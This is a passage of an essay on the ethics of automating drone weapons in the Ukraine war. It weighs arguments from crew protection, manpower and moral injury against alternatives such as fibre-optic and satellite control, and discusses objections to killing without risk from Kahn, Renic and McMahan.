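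Terminal guidance protects the crew mainly in indirect ways. A higher hit rate helps if commanders respond by ordering fewer launches, which also means fewer deliveries. Terminal guidance may also let a crew sit further back. A drone far from its pilot tends to lose the signal when it drops behind trees or hills near the target, but with terminal guidance the link only has to last until the pilot has marked the target from above. The drone's battery then limits how far back the crew can sit.

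Autonomous target selection could do more to protect crews. A drone that needs no instructions after launch gives the enemy no control signal to trace, and the crew could leave its position while the drone is still in the air. But somebody still has to bring the drone within range, arm it and launch it. If the army wants to know what the drone hit, it also has to send something to look. In the Ukrainian "Terminator" trial, the army checked the results with piloted drones, and the enemy can trace a crew that flies such a drone by radio.

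Neither kind of automation protects people on the road or in their barracks. In November 2026 Ukraine claimed to have destroyed a Rubikon base and training facility in the occupied port of Berdyansk. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Wipes Out Base of Russia's Elite Rubicon Drone Unit* put casualties at up to 100. If that figure is roughly right, the strike did more harm to operators than many successful searches for individual crews would have.

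Travel seems to be among the largest dangers, so some of the best protection may come from simpler machines, such as ground robots that can carry drones and batteries over the last few kilometres without a driver. These robots have become important enough that Rubikon attacks them as well, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Losing a robot costs money, but using one may save the soldier who would have driven the pickup.

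### Steering through a cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies. The cable defeats jammers, lets the pilot steer until impact, and leaves the enemy no radio signal to trace.

Fibre-optic drones made up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used by September 2026, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*). The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, and the cable probably appeals more because it defeats jamming than because it hides the crew. Still, the figure shows that a force fighting at the front can use fibre for most of its drones.

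The main drawback of fibre-optic control is shorter range, because the reel takes up weight that could otherwise go to batteries or explosive. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian drone maker is pitching its new five-inch strike FPV*, describes a small model that carries a kilogram and, according to its manufacturer, flies six kilometres on fibre. A crew using this drone to hit a target three kilometres behind the Russian line has to work within three kilometres of the line. The cable protects the crew from radio direction-finding, but the shorter range means they have to work deeper in the kill zone.

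Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, reports that a Chinese manufacturer offers reels of up to 100 kilometres on the Russian market, though this does not prove that a small drone can carry one together with a useful charge. Russian developers have reportedly also built fibre-optic drones that relay signals to other drones, which the Institute for the Study of War says extends their reach to as much as 60 kilometres.

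Drone crews face some danger at any range. An enemy who finds a drone's fibre-optic cable can in principle follow it back to the launch site. Rubikon, which hunts Ukrainian drone crews, also flies a fibre-optic drone called Prince Vandal, which the crews cannot stop with a jammer.

### Moving the pilot away from the front

A pilot who controls a drone by satellite doesn't have to be near the front. For *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways*, Farrell (2026) visited a team from Ukraine's 422nd Unmanned Systems Regiment. The team put Zozulia attack drones, each the size of a small car, on a catapult, then took shelter in a dugout and launched them. Pilots then flew the drones by satellite internet, and could have been anywhere in Ukraine.

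Satellite control brings part of the Reaper crew's safety to a much cheaper aircraft. It protects the pilot very well, but the launch team is still in the field and in some danger, though less than before. One member of that team, who had spent years flying smaller drones much closer to the front, told Farrell that the work was now "all a lot easier" and that the new drones "don't lose signal".

It is also more expensive. The American-built Hornet, which carries a Starlink terminal, sells for around $5,000, while a basic FPV costs a few hundred dollars. An army will more readily pay that to destroy a fuel truck 100 kilometres behind the line than to attack two soldiers in a trench. So far the 422nd Regiment has used such aircraft mainly for what Ukrainians call middle strikes, from about 35 to 300 kilometres beyond the front, and has relied on ordinary FPVs for closer targets.

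Ukraine also depends on SpaceX to keep Starlink working. Launch teams may become less safe, since Russia has given Rubikon the task of countering these middle strikes in Russian-occupied territory.

There are also options between the cable and the satellite. A second drone can hover or circle high up and relay the radio signal, as the 422nd Regiment does with some of its shorter-range attack drones. A larger "mothership" can carry small drones part of the way and release them. Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, noted that motherships were on the rise. Both methods let a crew work from further back while a person steers, although a radio relay can still be jammed.

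### The right comparison for the third premise

The third premise of the argument from force protection is that no less morally objectionable means lowers the risk to operators as well. Whether this is true depends on the alternatives considered. A commander in Ukraine could instead use a radio-controlled, fibre-optic or satellite-controlled drone, or change how crews travel and receive supplies. Automated drones compare very well with crewed aircraft over enemy territory, but nobody is proposing that FPV pilots fly those instead.

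For a pilot in Nevada, the comparison hardly matters, because automation would save almost no operator's life whatever one compares it with.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a brigade near the front loses ten drone crew members in a year. Five die on the way in or out, three die because the enemy traced their radio signal, and two die when bombs hit positions the enemy found in some other way. If crews otherwise behave as before, autonomous target selection would save at most the three whose signal was traced. A fibre-optic link would save the same three and keep a pilot in control until impact. Satellite control would save those three and any pilots among the other seven.

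On these assumptions, the third premise is false for autonomous target selection. Control by fibre-optic cable or satellite protects the crew at least as well, and a person can still turn the drone away from a civilian. The premise is more plausible if autonomy changes how crews behave, for example by letting them leave a position in minutes instead of staying for days. Satellite control also allows this, since the launch team has nothing more to do once the drone is in the air, but with fibre the pilot normally stays at the other end of the cable.

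The case for automation is therefore strongest where the alternatives work badly. Trees may snag the cable, the target may be beyond its reach, and the unit may have no spare satellite terminals. The commander may then have to choose between an ordinary radio drone and one with terminal guidance. If the guided drone needs fewer launches and lets the crew stay a few kilometres further back, it could well be the safest option available.

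Justifying autonomous target selection in the same forest takes a further argument. Its special advantage is that the crew can stop transmitting and leave, so its value depends on how many crews die because they transmit or have to stay for the flight. Neither army has published that number. If most crew members die on the road, as the reporters and StrategyPage suggest, it would save few of them, and a longer-range drone or a few more supply robots might save more.

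## Manpower, mental harm and guilt

A fibre-optic drone hides its crew's signal but needs as many trained people as a drone flown by radio, which is a serious drawback for a country with far fewer soldiers than its enemy. This need for people gives supporters of automation an argument that doesn't depend on how many operators die. If software does part of a crew's work, an outnumbered defender can hold the same line with fewer people and conscript fewer citizens.

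Ukrainian officials told CSIS that their central aim is to take soldiers out of direct combat, because Russia has many more soldiers and Ukraine has little time to train replacements. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People steered all of these machines remotely. The attack kept infantry out of the fighting without any autonomy, but it presumably needed many operators.

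### How many people a strike takes

An FPV team usually has three to six members, including a pilot, a navigator, a technician and someone to guard the position (Macaulay, 2026, *In the era of precise mass, FPVs are outgrowing the pilot*). According to Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?*, Ukraine's armed forces say about 80,000 of their people take part in drone operations in some way. The number of pilots is secret, but pilots and commanders who spoke to the newspaper guessed 25,000 to 40,000.

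New pilots take months to train. The FPV course at one army training centre lasts nearly two months, and a commander in one brigade said pilots then need about three months of supervised flying before they can do most missions alone. Macaulay reports that Ukraine's defence ministry counted just over 5,000 newly trained operators in 2025, of whom 437 earned the top certificate. The drone maker Skyfall claims its schools have trained more than 20,000 since 2023, some of them experienced pilots learning a new aircraft. The ministry's count probably leaves out much of the training that companies and combat units provide.

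CSIS reported that people can learn to use a drone with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. This estimate comes from interviews with officials and manufacturers, and it is not comparable with the five months above. A day may be enough to learn the software, but a new operator also has to learn to plan a route, read the terrain and judge whether the man beside a truck is a soldier. If an army shortened the whole course to match, people with almost no practice at choosing targets would be choosing them.

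Terminal guidance doesn't make anyone on the team redundant, because the pilot still flies most of the way. More capable software might replace the pilot, but Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces recruit roughly two people for non-flying jobs for every pilot, so about two thirds of the posts would remain. The saving would be much larger if one person could direct many drones at once. The Ukrainian company Sine.Engineering claims that its own Pasika system makes this possible. Michael Kofman, a military analyst, told Macaulay that companies are working to automate much of the pilot's job, and that a mature version may well not arrive until after the war.

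### Fewer flights or more hits

For now, most of the possible saving comes from wasting fewer flights. In 2024, an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters that most FPV units hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 percent. He predicted that AI would raise the rate to about 80 percent (*Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, The Christian Science Monitor). CSIS, which put the hit rate without AI at only 10 to 20 percent, added that with AI, crews could use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

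Nobody has published a controlled comparison, and the benefit depends heavily on the pilot's skill. Raising the hit rate to 80 percent would multiply hits by eight for a novice who hits 10 percent of the time, but by only 1.6 for a pilot who already hits half the time.

A crew of four with a hit rate of 30 percent needs about 3.3 flights per hit. At 70 percent, it needs about 1.4. The table shows what this could mean for a crew that now scores three hits a month, where one exposure is one crew member's part in one flight.

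| Commander's choice | Hit rate | Flights a month | Hits a month | Exposures a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before terminal guidance | 30% | 10 | 3 | 40 |
| Keep hits the same | 70% | 4.3 | 3 | 17 |
| Keep flights the same | 70% | 10 | 7 | 40 |
| Aim for ten hits | 70% | 14.3 | 10 | 57 |

If the number of hits stays the same, the crew's exposure falls by more than half. Alternatively, 43 crews could do the work of 100, which would free 228 people. No one is freed if the number of flights stays the same.

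The last row is close to what Ukraine's drone commander wants. In NV's *Brovdi touts 'Standard 10' to boost Russian losses via drone crews* (2026), Robert Brovdi says that the average strike crew makes about three confirmed hits a month, and he sets a target of ten, counting only hits on soldiers, not vehicles. He aims to hit twice as many Russians as Russia can mobilise. Real crews fly far more often than the table assumes, but the proportions hold for any number of flights. Raising the hit rate from 30 to 70 percent multiplies hits by 2.3, while Brovdi wants 3.3 times as many. To reach ten, crews would have to fly about 43 percent more often unless they also found better targets.

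Other evidence suggests that armies turn better accuracy into more hits. Ukraine plans to build 7 million military drones in 2026, according to Frontliner's *Ukraine’s soldiers in 2026* (2026). CSIS put the 2024 total at nearly 2 million. An executive at NORDA Dynamics, which makes targeting software, told Reuters that the software had enabled strikes on targets well protected by jamming that had previously not been worth the cost, so these strikes were additional. Production is only a rough guide to the number of flights, but nothing here suggests that commanders are using accuracy to give crews more rest.

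Brovdi also said that crews of the same type in his own forces hit 15.2 Russian soldiers a month, five times the general average. His crews may have better equipment, including software. But if most of the difference comes from training and organisation, bringing ordinary crews up to that standard would save more manpower than terminal guidance would.

Hitting more targets can still be a good reason to automate. When a drone stops an assault, it protects the infantry in the trench, who may be in more danger than the drone's crew. A defender with a just cause may reasonably put protecting the infantry ahead of making its drone crews' work easier. The soldiers who benefit are then not the ones the argument from force protection usually describes.

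The claim about conscription needs more support. Conscription takes away people's freedom and often risks their lives, so a state that could defend itself equally well with fewer conscripts should do so. But this supports automation only if the state actually calls up fewer people, and a government that is losing ground is more likely to keep its conscripts and add drones. Russia can also automate. Macaulay reports that Ukraine aims to build about 19,000 FPVs a day, roughly Russia's estimated capacity. If the two countries can match each other in drones but not in people, replacing people with drones helps Ukraine more. If Russia builds more drones or better software, Ukraine could lose that advantage and still need its conscripts.

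### Riesen's extended principle

Erich Riesen's case for autonomous weapons also rests on protecting soldiers from harms other than death. In his Blog of the APA essay, he extends Strawser's principle to require that a state spare its soldiers "unnecessary moral, psychological, and lethal risk". Psychological risks include depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Moral risk is the risk of becoming blameworthy for a serious wrong. Riesen thinks that being blameworthy is bad for a person even if no court punishes them.

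Riesen imagines a proposed strike on a house containing three terrorists and three civilians. Either one commander decides, or a panel of 11 ethicists, civilians and officers votes in secret. Suppose both would wrongly approve the strike. Riesen prefers the panel because it spreads the guilt. He compares guilt to pain, where one unit each for 100 people is better than 100 units for one person. In his view, doubling one person's culpability more than doubles its badness, while doubling the number of equally culpable people only doubles it.

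For example, suppose the badness of a person's culpability is the square of its amount. If a commander carries 11 units alone, the badness is 121. If 11 panel members carry one unit each, the total is only 11. The total would also be lower with a panel under any other formula in which badness grows faster than culpability, provided that the culpability divides into equal shares.

When several people share in an act, the guilt often isn't divided by their number. If three men beat a stranger to death, each is much more than a third as guilty as a lone killer would be. Under the squared formula, the panel is better only if each member carries less than about 30 percent of the guilt the commander would have carried alone. If each carries half, the panel's total burden is about 333, nearly three times the commander's.

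Riesen thinks automation resembles the panel, because it spreads the blame for a wrongful killing among the many people who designed, tested and approved the weapon. But automation could also concentrate guilt. If one operator directs ten drones that ten operators used to fly, and remains answerable for what they do, that operator may bear as much guilt as the ten did together. Riesen's own view of guilt would then be a reason not to automate.

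### What studies of drone crews have found

Most of the research covers American crews who work far from danger. Chappelle and colleagues, in *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), surveyed 715 members of US Air Force drone crews who had witnessed at least one traumatic event during their work. Of these, 6.15 percent met the symptom criteria for PTSD, and the odds were higher for people who worked 51 hours a week or more.

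The US Army's drone operators seem to have PTSD less often than other soldiers. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) uses the records of 678,548 enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014, including 2,856 drone operators. Doctors had diagnosed PTSD in 3.26 percent of the operators and 6.87 percent of the others. The operators were younger and had seen less combat, but their rate of diagnosis was still 34 percent lower after the researchers adjusted for such differences. Doctors screened operators less often, so they may have missed some cases. Among soldiers who were screened, operators and others had similar scores after adjustment.

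The two rates aren't directly comparable. Chappelle and colleagues counted symptoms among volunteers who had all seen something traumatic, while Nelson and colleagues counted diagnoses among everyone in the job, and most Army drones are used only for surveillance. Neither result suggests that PTSD is common among drone crews.

Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016) reported similar results from another small study in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress*. They gave questionnaires to 41 Israeli operators and found no sign of clinical PTSD, although 22 percent reported mild depression. Operators with more than three years in the job had average depression scores about twice as high as newer ones, but still within the normal range. All the participants had volunteered, so the most distressed operators may not have taken part.

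Besides PTSD, Riesen has in mind moral injury, which is lasting distress after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs. *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026) studied about 370 drone personnel and found that moral injury was most strongly linked to events that involved non-combatants or left people feeling responsible. It does not report how many people had a moral injury. Research on the subject is thin enough that the final draft of the US defence bill in December 2025 directed the Pentagon to study PTSD, burnout and moral injury in drone crews, according to DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025).

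Ukrainian crews work under very different conditions. They are defending their own country, often under fire, and may know the infantry they see on screen. For *UAV Operators' Return to Civilian Life* (2026), Skorokhod, Zlobina and Kudelia interviewed 39 former operators, 27 of whom had seen combat before joining a drone unit. The researchers chose people with varied experiences, so the interviews can't show how common any experience is among operators.

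Most of these veterans did not count killing enemy soldiers among the hardest parts of the job. Some felt joy after a successful strike, and others felt only that they had done their work. They found it harder to watch their own infantry come under fire when they could do nothing to help, or to fly low over bodies to identify friends. But killing did trouble some of them deeply, including one man who thought of Ukrainian soldiers every time he saw a Russian die.

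### Would automation spare them?

These interviews weaken the psychological half of Riesen's case. If helpless watching hurts operators more than striking does, software that takes over the strike removes the less harmful part of the job. It could even make operators more helpless, because a pilot who has handed a drone over to terminal guidance may see a civilian step into view on a second drone's camera and be unable to turn the first one away.

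An army could spare its operators mental harm by having nobody watch the strikes, but then it would not know whom it had hit. Riesen's simplest point still holds, since a force with fewer operators has fewer people who could be traumatised. But commanders would have to cut the number of operators, and Brovdi's target suggests that they would rather have more hits.

It is also unclear whether people suffer less when they share responsibility. In a reply to a reader, Riesen called the idea that they do a "hunch". Chappelle and colleagues found that airmen who had more often felt *shared* responsibility for the injury or death of bystanders were more likely to meet the criteria for PTSD. So sharing responsibility doesn't remove the harm, but it may still reduce it, since the researchers did not compare these airmen with people who felt solely responsible.

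Jonathan Alexander, a US Navy officer, doubts that operators would feel detached from what an autonomous weapon does. In *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025), he compares them to a company commander who trains Marines and sends them out. The commander can't control each Marine's actions, yet feels responsible if one commits a crime. Alexander expects operators to become similarly "enmeshed" with their machines. He bases this view on philosophy and on research about soldiers who grew attached to their robots, not on a study of people who have used autonomous weapons.

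A person can feel guilty without being guilty. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel terrible in a way that a bystander won't. An operator whose drone misidentifies a farmer could be in the same position. Automation would have lowered his moral risk, as Riesen defines it, but not his distress.

### Reluctance as a protection for others

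In *Drones Risk and Moral Injury* (2019), Christian Enemark argues that people's unwillingness to become or remain drone operators limits how much violence a government can carry out with drones. He points to a chronic shortage of American drone crews. Others had attributed the shortage to stress and long shifts, and Enemark suggests that the risk of moral injury may also keep people away.

In the manpower argument, the same shortage is a problem to solve. Which view is right depends partly on the war. Russian troops may take another village if Ukraine runs short of operators, but when a government can't find enough people willing to carry out unjustified killings, the shortage protects the victims. Automation weakens the limit that a shortage of operators places on both governments, and it could also affect how often states use force.

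Reluctance can also affect a single strike. One Ukrainian veteran told Skorokhod and colleagues that his unit could have dropped explosives from a drone on Russian soldiers in a building where civilians were sheltering in the basement, but did not because "we're still human beings". Orders also forbade strikes with civilians in the target area, so the restraint did not come from the operators' feelings alone. Other strikes went ahead with civilians present. One participant justified this by saying that a brigade's job was to protect its infantry.

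Operators' emotions can also make them more dangerous. One veteran recalled killing out of anger, and later not having his morning coffee until he had killed someone. In *Risks and Robots*, Olsthoorn and Royakkers cite a US Army survey in which soldiers who were angry or had lost a comrade were more likely to say they had mistreated civilians. Software has no anger or fear for its own safety, so an army could program it to hold fire whenever a target is unclear. But it also has no reluctance to fire in situations its designers did not foresee. Nobody has measured which of these differences matters more.

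An operator in a half-automated system might feel much less reluctance. Olsthoorn and Royakkers cite psychological research in which people who felt they had little control were more likely to go along with harmful decisions, and they expect this to affect soldiers who only monitor a machine. Riesen accepts that diluted responsibility might make a drone pilot more careless, but says it can't change how an autonomous weapon behaves. That is true once the weapon is in the air, but people still decide where to send it and how many mistakes to tolerate, and they may decide less carefully if each of them feels only slightly responsible.

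### Guilt that someone deserves

Sparing an operator guilt is plainly good when he has done nothing wrong, but less clearly good when he has. A soldier who could take a pill to sleep soundly after shooting a prisoner would feel better, but he would also be less likely to confess, make amends or refuse the next time. Olsthoorn and Royakkers discuss a real proposal with some of the same faults, in which crews would see abstract images instead of live video. This would probably reduce the crews' stress, but they warn that it would also dehumanise the people on the ground.

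Riesen's proposal differs from the pill because he wants to move guilt from young soldiers to senior commanders, companies and governments, "exactly where it ought to be". This is a reasonable aim if those people made the decisions that led to the death. A 20-year-old conscript who flies a drone at a target that his superiors chose deserves only part of the blame. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst whom Alexander quotes, accepts that autonomous weapons would presumably leave fewer soldiers with moral injuries, but insists that "someone should bear the moral burden of war."

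Riesen writes that responsibility, "and hopefully guilt", will move up the chain. Guilt may not, because an engineer who set an error rate two years earlier may never learn about the farmer the drone killed. If neither the operator nor the engineer feels responsible, automation has reduced people's guilt without making the killing any less wrong.

Riesen also claims that no other feasible method would lower these risks as much. The studies suggest some methods worth trying first. Colon Rivera and colleagues found that support from leaders was linked to less moral injury, particularly a weaker sense of betrayal. Working fewer than 51 hours a week was linked to lower odds of PTSD symptoms. Neither finding proves that such changes would help, but an army could test both without taking a human out of the decision to kill. Shorter hours require more crews or fewer flights, and either is difficult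 for an outnumbered army. Terminal guidance could make shorter hours feasible if commanders kept the number of hits fixed and gave crews the time it saved.

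## Killing without being at risk

The arguments from force protection, manpower and moral injury all treat an operator's safety as a gain. Some philosophers think complete safety creates a moral problem. In their view, soldiers may kill one another only because each endangers the other, so a soldier whom the enemy cannot reach has no right to kill.

### Kahn's argument from mutual risk

The best-known statement of this view is Paul Kahn's *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). Kahn, a law professor at Yale, published it three years after NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, in which the alliance lost nobody in combat. His argument has five steps:

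1. Soldiers don't choose their wars and can hardly refuse to fight, so they are morally innocent.
2. Killing an innocent person needs a special justification.
3. In battle, soldiers on each side endanger those on the other, so each may kill to defend himself and his comrades.
4. If one side runs no risk, its soldiers are not defending themselves, and they lose this justification.
5. Any force they still use must follow the rules of policing, under which they may harm only the guilty.

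McMahan's *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control* (2012), in a book edited by Strawser, quotes Kahn's principle as "a right to exercise self-defense within the conditions of mutual imposition of risk". This right does not depend on the cause a soldier fights for. The paradox is that every army tries to make its own soldiers safer, but an army that succeeded completely would lose its permission to fight.

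Holding armed forces to the rules of policing would be a drastic change. Simpson (2015) explains in *Super Soldiers and Technological Asymmetry* that an air force may bomb an enemy outpost even if the soldiers there are not about to attack anyone. Police are not allowed to blow up a building even if they know that everyone inside is planning a killing spree. They have to try to arrest them, and may shoot to kill only when someone's life is in immediate danger.

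Sebastian Kaempf argues in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War* that killing in war is justified only if each side endangers the other in the war as a whole. The risks can be unequal, and he accepts that armies always look for an advantage. But he thinks American warfare since 1991 has increasingly failed to meet the requirement of mutual risk. In his view, the United States could fix this either by exposing its soldiers to more danger or by replacing killing with arrests and non-lethal weapons. He doesn't say how much danger would be enough.

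If a strike is wrong because its crew is safe in Nevada, the first remedy oddly implies that the air force could make the same strike permissible by putting the crew in an aircraft that the enemy might shoot down. The people on the ground would be no better off, and the crew might die too. Under Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk, exposing the crew this way would be wrong.

Kaempf also believes that the *legal* permission to kill depends on mutual risk. But Protocol I contains no such condition.

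### Does a defender owe an aggressor a fair fight?

McMahan rejects Kahn's account because it forbids too much. Suppose a foreign army intervenes to stop a genocide against people who cannot fight back. The killers are not threatening the foreign soldiers, so the soldiers cannot claim self-defence, and the killers could continue to deny them that claim by ignoring them. Kahn allows intervention where the parties to a conflict are already using force against each other symmetrically, which leaves out the most defenceless victims, who need help most.

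Kahn's account leaves out the defence of people other than one's comrades. A police marksman on a roof is in no danger from a man holding a knife to a hostage's throat. The marksman may still shoot if nothing else will save the hostage, because she is in danger. On McMahan's theory, the knifeman is liable because he is responsible for an unjust threat, whoever faces it.

Strawser argues that an operator's safety is a good thing when the operator has a just cause. An aggressor had no right to attack, so he can't complain that the defenders are too well protected. Walzer accepted this reasoning for ordinary crime. In a passage quoted in *The Traditional Theory of the Just War*, he wrote that a bank robber has no right to defend himself against the bank's defenders. He thought war was different, because soldiers who are legally obliged to fight have little personal choice.

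Even so, Walzer's theory doesn't require a fair fight either, because the person shooting at a soldier may not be among the people that soldier endangers. Walzer did write about Kosovo that "You can't kill unless you are prepared to die", which McMahan finds obscure. McMahan suggests it may mean only that soldiers must not protect themselves by shifting risk to civilians. That would limit how they use drones but not prohibit drones altogether.

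The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff's position is harder to place. Simpson lists him among those who think a gross mismatch limits the right to kill, while Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, say his concerns differ from Kahn's.

Many people still find something shameful in killing from complete safety. Olsthoorn discusses the example of the poet Robert Graves, who had a bathing German soldier in his sights during the First World War but could not bring himself to shoot. Graves handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the man. The political theorist Yvonne Chiu, whom Olsthoorn cites, thinks reluctant shooters like Graves make a category mistake, because war was never meant to give both sides an equal chance.

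Graves's reluctance to shoot the bather does him credit, but it is a poor guide to whether shooting would have wronged the man. That depends on whether he was liable to attack, however much risk the shooter took. Courage affects how much we admire a soldier, so an operator in Nevada may deserve less admiration than a soldier in a dugout and still have just as much right to fire.

Simpson, who has some sympathy with Kahn, finds another flaw in the argument. If a powerful state's crews are perfectly safe and it must therefore arrest its enemies instead of bombing them, it has to send soldiers to make the arrests. A man whose rifle was useless against a drone can easily kill a soldier at his door, so the state's forces are no longer safe and the reason for requiring arrests no longer applies. Simpson adds that fighters may resist arrest to the death, which could prolong the conflict and kill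 more people on both sides.

### Older weapons and Renic's limit

Soldiers have long tried to kill from beyond the enemy's reach. Rebera and Wood note that a church council condemned the "murderous art of crossbowmen and archers" in 1139. Armies still went on to adopt rifles, artillery and bombers. Strawser, quoted by Jenkins, calls drones an extension of this "long historical trajectory". If the killer's safety alone made killing wrong, a gunner shelling an enemy who had no artillery would be a murderer, and few people believe that.

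The long history of killing without risk does not show that it is right. Kaempf describes the Battle of Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, where machine guns helped a British-led army kill about 11,000 Sudanese while losing 48 of its own. Europeans hardly asked whether such one-sided killing was justified, because they did not apply their rules of war to people they considered savages. But the British were there to conquer, and they slaughtered the wounded, which would both have been wrong even if thousands of British soldiers had died.

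Neil Renic's *Asymmetric Killing* (2020) offers a more careful version of the objection. Renic accepts that snipers and bomber crews may kill people who can't reach them. He is concerned with "structural" risk, the danger that one armed force as a whole poses to another. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Asymmetric Killing* explains that this is why an army may attack barracks and supply convoys. A sleeping recruit belongs to a force that threatens the other side, even though he threatens nobody himself at that moment.

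A sniper's victim may be helpless, but other soldiers in the victim's army are shooting at the sniper's comrades. Renic contrasts this ordinary asymmetry with American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, where the United States had no significant force on the ground. He argues that the people under the drones there could not endanger the attacking force at all. The usual reasons for letting soldiers kill one another are then hard to apply.

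Renic thinks killing without being at risk poses a problem for several theories of just war. Walzer and McMahan both make liability to attack depend on some kind of threat. Other philosophers treat the rules of war as a bargain in which both sides accept limits to avoid something worse. Under this bargain, an army that cannot be hurt gets permission to kill and gives up very little in return.

Paul Vicars, who wrote the Strategy Bridge review, replies that Renic has found a problem with the strikes, not with the rules of war. If a campaign of drone strikes doesn't count as war, the attacker can't rely on wartime permissions and has to justify each killing in some other way. The Obama administration tried to do this by claiming its targets posed a direct and significant threat to Americans. Christian Enemark's *enduring problem of grey drone violence* (2021) is more suspicious of American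 practice. Enemark thinks the US government has seemed content to suggest that some of its strikes are neither war nor policing, and so escape the ordinary rules of both.

Vicars's reply seems right, but it leaves most of Renic's argument intact. If membership of an armed group no longer makes someone a target, the attacker has to show what that particular person threatens to do. But someone preparing to bomb a market threatens the shoppers, even if he can't hurt the American military. A target therefore poses no real threat only if he endangers nobody, which is a much stricter condition than being unable to shoot back.

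Simpson argues that Kahn's paradox can arise even on McMahan's theory, because an aggressor may be so weak that killing him is no longer justified. This is true if the aggressor is too weak to harm anyone. But Simpson measures the threat by the danger to the stronger side's soldiers, while McMahan also counts danger to other people.

The philosopher Jai Galliott makes a different point in *Uninhabited aerial vehicles and the asymmetry objection*, a reply to Strawser. As Simpson summarises it, a state with an enormous technological advantage can usually respond to aggression without full-scale fighting, so war is seldom its last resort when it does fight. This gives powerful states good reason to look harder for alternatives. The argument is weaker when a massacre is under way, since drones and satellites don't by themselves give a state a peaceful way to stop it in time.

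### Three cases

Kahn, Renic and McMahan disagree less about particular strikes than their theories suggest. The table applies their views to three cases and assumes that no civilians are nearby.

| Case | Kahn | Renic | McMahan |
|---|---|---|---|
| An FPV pilot under fire near the front attacks an enemy soldier | The pilot may kill, whichever side he is on | The ordinary rules of war apply | The pilot may kill only if his side has a just cause |
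| A crew in Nevada attacks a fighter who is shooting at its country's ground troops | The crew may kill to defend its comrades | The ordinary rules of war apply, because the two forces endanger each other | The crew may kill only if the troops have a just cause |
| A crew in Nevada attacks a member of an armed group who threatens nobody soon | The crew may not kill; police should try to arrest him | The rules of war give no clear permission | The crew may kill only if he is responsible for a probable, unjust threat and nobody can prevent it less harmfully |

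The objection to killing without being at risk is easiest to answer for a drone pilot near the front, because each army hunts the other's drone crews. The objection does not apply even if the pilot moves to a safe city and flies by satellite, because his army's infantry is still at risk in the trenches. McMahan's objection to the invader's pilot does not depend on whether that pilot is safe.

A drone crew defending ground troops from a fighter who is shooting at them is completely safe, but even Kahn's principle seems to allow the crew to fire, because it covers the defence of comrades. Kahn's answer is less clear if the fighter is shooting at villagers instead. Most people would think the crew had at least as much reason to stop him.

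Only the third case poses a serious problem, and the word "soon" is important in it. Police normally have to wait until a threat is imminent. McMahan treats this requirement as a rough substitute for asking how likely the harm is and whether it can be prevented another way. Suppose the man has planned several bombings, is preparing another for next month, and is protected by authorities who won't arrest him. Killing him now may be the only way to save his victims. If he is instead a teenager paid to guard a checkpoint, with no part in any planned attack, the same argument gives no reason to kill him.

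These judgements depend on whom the target threatens, whether he is responsible for that threat, and whether killing him is necessary to stop it, not on whether the operators are at risk. Sending a crewed aircraft through heavy fire to kill the teenager would not make his death any more justified. If a crew in Nevada replaced a pilot who had been protecting ground troops, the fighter shooting at those troops would be just as liable to be killed.

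The attackers' safety still matters indirectly. A crew that nobody can shoot at has time to watch, check and wait, so it has less excuse for killing someone by mistake. An enemy who can't reach the attackers may also be too weak to justify a war, or may attack easier targets instead.

### What automation adds

Automation can't make a Reaper crew much safer, so Kahn's objection applies to remote control as much as to autonomous weapons. Crews near the front remain exposed even when their drones are automated, and war is far from riskless for an army that sends people through the kill zone with a truck full of drones.

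Someone might object that a machine has no life to defend and so can never kill in self-defence. In *Just War Contra Drone Warfare*, Hall makes a related argument about remotely controlled drones. Soldiers are supposed to gain the right to kill one another by each giving up the right not to be killed. A drone cannot be killed, so it has nothing to give up, and Hall concludes that its killing of human soldiers is closer to execution than to war.

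The obvious reply is that a drone is a weapon and needs no rights of its own. Hall answers that weapons don't usually move around a battlefield by themselves or carry other weapons. But a cruise missile also finds its way to a target without a pilot, and an FPV drone that explodes on impact is much more like a missile than a soldier. The people who launch it are the ones who need a justification, and they have one if they are protecting somebody from an unjust attack. Hall also limits the argument to asymmetric wars and says it would no longer be relevant if both sides had drones, as they do in Ukraine.

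Automation matters more for how well an attacker can judge the threat. A person still makes that judgement with terminal guidance, but autonomous target selection leaves it to software. In a trench line with no civilians, looking like an enemy soldier is fairly good evidence of belonging to a dangerous force. Appearance would be almost worthless as evidence in the third case, because the man's liability depends on his plans and on whether anyone could arrest him. McMahan writes that "there are no sensors that can detect moral liability to attack."

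Human soldiers have no such sensors either, and commanders can settle some of these questions before launch because they know which war they are fighting and can restrict a drone to one stretch of front. To strike a particular person far from any battlefield, commanders would have to investigate that person first, and by then they would have chosen the target themselves. Autonomous target selection is therefore least suitable for the strikes that trouble Kahn and Renic most.

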